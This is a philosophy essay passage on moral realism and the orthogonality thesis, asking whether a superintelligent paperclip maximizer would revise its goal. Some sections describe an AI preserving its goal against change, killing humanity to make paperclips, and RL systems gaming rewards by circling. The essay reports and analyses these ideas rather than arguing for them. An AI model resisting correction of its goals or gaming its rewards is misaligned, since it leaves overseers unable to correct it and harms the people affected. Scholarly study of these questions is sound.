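The accounts also differ over whether anything could make one agent's "good" better than another's. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) criticizes a view, like Yudkowsky's, on which a community's attitudes determine which natural property its word "good" picks out, and the word then keeps that meaning even when we talk about situations in which attitudes are different. Suppose our word picks out property N and another community's picks out N*. When we say the good is N and they say it is N*, both communities speak truly. Street objects that no standard independent of everybody's evaluative attitudes could show that either community has the better sense of the word. Neither is making a mistake, so she thinks the view is not really a form of realism.

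Williamson answers that both communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If we had used the numeral "2" to mean three, the formula "E = mc²" would have expressed something false, but the law of physics would have been the same. Similarly, attitudes may determine that "good" picks out N without determining whether saving the child has N. He makes the same reply in *Good as usual* (2025).

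This is a good reply to Street's official definition of realism, which requires only that some evaluative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes. But the Pebblesorters meet that definition too, since whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Williamson acknowledges that many philosophers want morality to interest all responsible agents. He suggests that people could gradually remove the parochial elements from their moral views, as physicists have from their picture of the world, and says it is an open question how far they could get.

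Dasgupta shows how a claim can be independent of anyone's point of view and still reflect the people who make it. Whether a footballer is offside depends only on where the players are when a teammate passes the ball, whoever is judging. But people invented the offside rule for a game they enjoy. "Electrons are negatively charged" seems more objective, because electrons form a natural kind whether or not anyone recognises it. Perhaps "good" is like "offside", and some things really are good, although other creatures would have no reason to sort the world that way. Dasgupta's main thesis is that objectivity is itself partly a normative notion. If so, we can't establish that our "good" is more objective than another community's without making a normative claim.

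### Knowing both sets of truths

Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, accepts Williamson's reply but thinks it leaves open the practical question of what to do. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might learn all the truths that both communities express. She would then know that she ought to kill one person to save five, and that she ought* not to, where "ought*" means what Twin Earthlings mean by "ought". She can't do both. It doesn't help to point out that she ought to do what she ought to do, because she also ought* to do what she ought* to do.

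Clarke-Doane concludes that if there are facts about what we ought to do, knowing them does not settle what to do. His argument extends Moore's point that we can know everything else about a thing and still wonder whether it is good. Unlike Horgan and Timmons's argument, his doesn't depend on what words mean. Even if both communities meant the same thing by "ought", the visitor could think of the other property and wonder whether to be guided by it instead.

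Matti Eklund developed a closely related problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). His character Bad Guy does bad things because of bad desires, and some realists, whom Eklund calls ardent realists, want to say that reality favours our side over his. Suppose another community's "ought" has the same *normative role* as ours, which means roughly that people draw the same kinds of conclusion from it. For example, they might stop deliberating once they have applied it, or criticise those who ignore it. If their word applies to different acts from ours, it may truly apply to what Bad Guy does. The two sides are then in symmetrical positions, and it is hard to see what it would mean for reality to favour ours. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), Eklund puts the problem in the first person, asking what to make of knowing that I ought to do one thing and ought* (the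 other community's "ought") to do another when I can't do both.

An ardent realist could reply that a word's normative role determines which acts it applies to. Two words with the same role would then always apply to the same acts, so Eklund's community would be impossible. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this idea does nothing to secure ardent realism and that ardent realists do not need it. In any case, the idea would not help against the maximizer, which has no concept with that role.

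Other realists appeal to naturalness. Some properties, such as being an electron, mark real divisions in the world, while others, such as being either an electron or a sandwich, lump unrelated things together. If N is more natural than N*, perhaps our community has the better concept. Eklund replies with a comparison, which Clarke-Doane repeats. Suppose two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one likes only foods that contain a certain chemical element. Its word may mark a more natural division, but we would not conclude that its members have better taste.

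Clarke-Doane adds that if naturalness is purely descriptive, that leaves open whether to be guided by it. If it is normative, then N* will be natural* in Twin Earth's sense, and the visitor will have to choose between being natural and being natural*. The appeal to naturalness could also favour the wrong side, the Pebblesorters, because being prime seems a far more natural property than anything people have called good.

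In *Starry, Starry "Right"* (2025), Sarah McGrath challenges Clarke-Doane's argument. She argues that some facts do settle questions of this general kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane answers that "We ought to expect rain" doesn't follow from "It will rain". He adds that people who doubt a rule of logic can accept an argument's premises and still wonder whether to infer its conclusion.

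His answer seems too strong for ordinary cases, because someone who knows that it will rain already expects rain and has nothing left to settle. But this also means that we can learn little about action from McGrath's example. A person can know that she ought to stop a machine and not yet intend to stop it, so she still has something to settle.

McGrath also suggests that there may be no such thing as ought*, just as some philosophers think that nothing could be almost but not quite consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to consult facts about what we ought to do at all. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can reach him, but arguably not that helping would be good. Smith's complaint about moral fetishists relies on a similar thought. McGrath allows that people may go straight from ordinary facts to a decision,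 and suggests that moral theories might then explain *why* the things to do are the things to do. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make moral theory no more practical than psychology.

A realist might fairly reply that Clarke-Doane is asking for something no fact could supply. He agrees, since he holds that no fact of any kind settles what to do. Realists could then still believe in moral facts, but they would have to give up the hope that those facts settle what to do.

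According to Clarke-Doane, only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, provided that, like Gibbard, they treat the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. Answering that question results in an intention, and nobody can carry out two incompatible intentions at once. If these non-cognitivists are right, the bystander can tell the maximizer that it ought to stop the machine, and she doesn't have to add "by human standards". But she would be expressing a plan that conflicts with what the maximizer is doing, not pointing out a fact it has overlooked.

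## Whether understanding would change a goal held without approval

The maximizer may not share the bystander's plan, but she could still hope it will stop the machine once it has learned enough. Many people accept that an agent could start out with a goal it has never judged good, but doubt that a very intelligent agent would keep one. We expect a person who had spent years making paperclips for no reason to eventually ask what the point was.

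### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent's goal will change. Bostrom writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" because a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely.

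Bostrom also gives a reason to expect final goals to last. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to it. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes murder now and expects that taking the pill would lead to it. The maximizer would likewise refuse to start caring about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom allows exceptions here too, such as an agent that might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

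One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it. If Hume was right that beliefs never motivate without a desire, the objection fails. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to human beliefs and desires.

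He says something similar about rationality. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could be unable to grasp them and still be superb at finding means to its ends. These replies are enough to support a claim about what is possible, but a critic can fairly ask why an agent so good at discovering everything else would miss those facts.

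### Finding out what is right

*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a version of this realist hope. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and artificial agents will come to share moral values. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. The comparison with mathematics has some force, since a machine that can prove new theorems isn't limited to truths its builders already knew.

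But people can learn mathematical truths, such as which heaps the Pebblesorters would call correct, without acquiring new goals. *Against Coercion* also points out that we can break moral laws but not physical ones, so an agent might know the moral law and still break it. And if Clarke-Doane is right, knowing what one ought to do does not settle what to do.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says the realist needs three things to be true. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out. He adds that even if it holds, people may not be safe, because objective morality might favour replacing us with something that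 feels more pleasure.

Dung (2024) gives the fullest reply to the realist in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He grants that a superintelligence, a mind vastly superior to ours, might be the best at saying what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. The orthogonality thesis implies only that it might not care about what it ought to do. If its sole final goal is to make paperclips, moral reasoning gives it no motive to do anything else, and it normally has no instrumental reason to change that goal.

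Drawing on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Dung replies that this would at most make an immoral superintelligence unlikely, and that it connects intelligence with moral ability rather than with moral goals. This is a good answer if "responding" to someone's pain just means noticing that it matters morally. If it includes being moved by the pain, Railton's suggestion is also about goals, and Dung would have to dispute the evidence.

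### Must moral knowledge motivate everyone?

The last part of Häggström's Tall Order is close to universal internalism, the view that knowing what is right must motivate every agent that understands it. Yudkowsky, who hadn't heard of a standard name for this view, calls it "universalist moral internalism". It differs from the more common view that a sincere moral judgement motivates the person who makes it. On the common view, if the bystander sincerely judges that she ought to stop the machine, she is at least somewhat motivated to stop it. This implies nothing about the maximizer unless it also makes a sincere moral judgement. According to universal internalism, the maximizer can't understand what is right without being motivated by it.

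Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured the common kind of internalism, and about 45 per cent favoured externalism, its denial. The survey doesn't show how many held both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and they accept that other motives can override this motivation. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, or its other motives might override its moral judgements.

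Dung argues that even the strong version of the common view, which has no such conditions, would not make a superintelligence moral. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and not care about any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" in Hare's inverted-commas sense. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

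Unlike the common view, universal internalism really does conflict with the maximizer. Yudkowsky lists six ways to resolve the conflict, and each has a cost:

- **The reasoning about the maximizer has a hidden flaw.** Someone who thinks so has to find the flaw.
- **The maximizer isn't really intelligent.** This only renames a machine that might still be able to surround a star with solar collectors.
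- **It doesn't truly understand what is right.** "Understanding" must then be something the maximizer can lack while predicting with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about morality.
- **It isn't an intact mind, and this makes it less capable.** This is a claim about what such machines could do, so a sufficiently capable one would refute it.
- **Nothing is right, because a true moral argument would persuade everyone and none persuades the maximizer.** This sacrifices all moral truth to save one claim about it.
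- **Universal internalism is false.** We would have to accept that someone can understand perfectly well that an act is wrong and be wholly unmoved.

The last option seems to require giving up the least. The third is defensible if "understanding" what is right includes making a sincere moral judgement, but universal internalism then becomes the common view and no longer gives us any assurance about what the maximizer will do.

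Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, shows how much the fourth option would commit us to. He defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this for some goal must say that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with that goal, and that a determined society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one.

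Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. A realist might answer that the same society would also fail to design a brilliant engineer who was always wrong about arithmetic. But the analogy is weak, because mistakes in arithmetic would make the engineer's bridges fall down, and indifference to people doesn't require an agent to make any mistakes about steel. To defend the fourth option, the realist would have to explain what indifference stops an agent from doing.

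### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who fear superintelligence rely on two different ideas of intelligence. They reconstruct the argument for danger as follows:

1. Superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
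3. So superintelligent machines threaten the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" in the first premise to mean general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. It includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether to carry on. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to let the child win, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. In the second premise, they take the word to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. They accept both premises on these readings, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

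Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at Go. To be dangerous, it would have to think about much more than the game. It might realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of such thoughts would never think that some things are more important than winning. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

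Häggström replies that a superintelligent machine could consider every thought on their list but might still reject some of them, since intelligence also keeps agents from accepting falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins", the machine will see that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same.

Häggström recognises that this reading of "better" is open to dispute, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose "better" means that people suffer less. The machine can then agree that sparing people is better and kill them anyway, because its goal has nothing to do with their suffering.

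Häggström argues that if a paperclip maximizer reflected on its final goal, it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would change its goal only in special circumstances. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy all the paperclips it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer accepts for the sake of the paperclips, without having been convinced that ecosystems are worth preserving.

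The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems really was the better goal. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal, and it must have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular because it assumed that agents can have stable final goals of this kind, which would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

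He was right to admit this, because if an agent gave up paperclips after reflection, we could always say that it had really wanted something else, but that would not tell us whether to expect agents to give up such goals. Müller and Cannon have some evidence here, since people do reflect on their goals and change them. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be more like their drives for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. He adds that people and machines are very different, so reasoning may shape people's final goals without shaping a machine's. His second suggestion is more convincing, because people seem to revise many goals they pursue for their own sake.

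### Working out what the goal is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine can't pursue "as many paperclips as possible" without working out what this means. It has to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap when used. It also has to decide whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If paperclips have to be potentially useful, the machine will be much less dangerous.

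Designers can't answer all these questions in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn its final goal. It could do this by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together. The objection is that learning a final goal seems impossible. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that coherence guides the process but is too formal to be a goal in its own right. People may do something similar when they work out what they really want.

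The machine's goals also have to fit with those of its future selves. Since software can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen extends this idea backwards, so the machine must also consider its designers' goals. There is no sharp line between their goals and other people's either, so the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

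The step backwards to the designers' wishes is the least convincing. The maximizer has a reason to care what its descendants want, because this will affect how many paperclips they make. Once the designers can no longer interfere, their wishes have no such effect. The maximizer could know exactly why they wanted paperclips and see no reason to want them for the same purpose. A definition of a paperclip that ignores usefulness can be just as coherent as one that includes it, so coherence doesn't settle the matter. Petersen concedes that his argument might not apply if designers could define a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

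Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks Petersen need not have made this concession. Even technical terms depend on other terms, and ultimately on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, mentions light, a vacuum and the second. If an agent discovers that the theory behind its goal is wrong, it will have to reinterpret the goal or give it up. We would be in the same position if someone asked us to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Totschnig is right that learning can change what an agent takes its goal to be, but the new interpretation might be no more worthwhile than the old one.

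Totschnig also argues, more ambitiously, that a goal has force only if it serves some value or principle. An agent with a general understanding of the world would understand this about goals, he argues, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. This assumes much of what is in dispute. If an agent can't have a goal without thinking it valid, the maximizer never had a goal. Otherwise, the maximizer may learn that people expect goals to have a justification and still pursue its own without one.

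Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, shares Totschnig's difficulty in imagining a superintelligence with such a rigid goal, but she isn't convinced that this shows one is impossible. She still expects some machines to change their goals, partly because no agent can perfectly predict the results of its actions, so one that would never knowingly change its utility function might do so by accident. But if a maximizer damaged its own program and began collecting staples, its goal would have changed because of a mistake rather than something it had understood.

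### Whether intelligence depends on particular goals

Dung thinks that to refute the orthogonality thesis, critics would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He sees some evidence against such a need in reinforcement learning, where designers can train a system to excel at earning more or less any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting rewards without playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. He also doubts that the evidence extends to systems trained in other ways.

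Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't be separated from values in this way. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so an intelligent agent has to ignore almost all of them. Heylighen thinks the agent uses its values to identify the relevant ones. For example, a bitter taste both signals poison to an animal and makes it spit out the berry.

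Heylighen thinks that language models acquire human values along with human knowledge, because they learn both from the same texts. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximized paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. He expects that an agent forced to care only about paperclips would be less creative and have too many possibilities to consider.

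No agent can consider everything, but a chess program can deal with this by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win. It can do this without judging whether winning is good. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn which facts tend to affect the number of paperclips and ignore the rest. It would sometimes miss the best policy, but it would still be pursuing paperclips.

Heylighen also defines values as "systematic preferences", which the maximizer already has. His argument is more persuasive as a prediction that capable agents will have many preferences rather than one. Even if that prediction is correct, an agent could have many goals without judging any of them good.

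*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study and improve how robots behave, also challenges the orthogonality thesis. It interprets its results, including those for the paperclip scenario, as evidence that systems naturally gain common sense as they approach general intelligence. In its language-model analysis of why fictional machines make bad decisions, misinterpreted instructions accounted for 14.8 per cent of cases, utilitarian calculation for 14.6 per cent, and lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent.

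Those percentages describe stories people made up. Good behaviour by real models would be better evidence about which agents we are likely to build, but only indirect evidence about which agents are possible. It also wouldn't show whether a model acted well because it judged something good.

Experimenters could test this more directly by asking a model which of two outcomes is better, then giving it a separate task where it could bring about either. If its choices matched its answers, that might only be because it had learned both from the same human texts. If it regularly chose the outcome it had called worse, it would seem to be pursuing something it did not judge better. But a strong internalist could reply that the model had only repeated what people say, without sincerely judging either outcome better.
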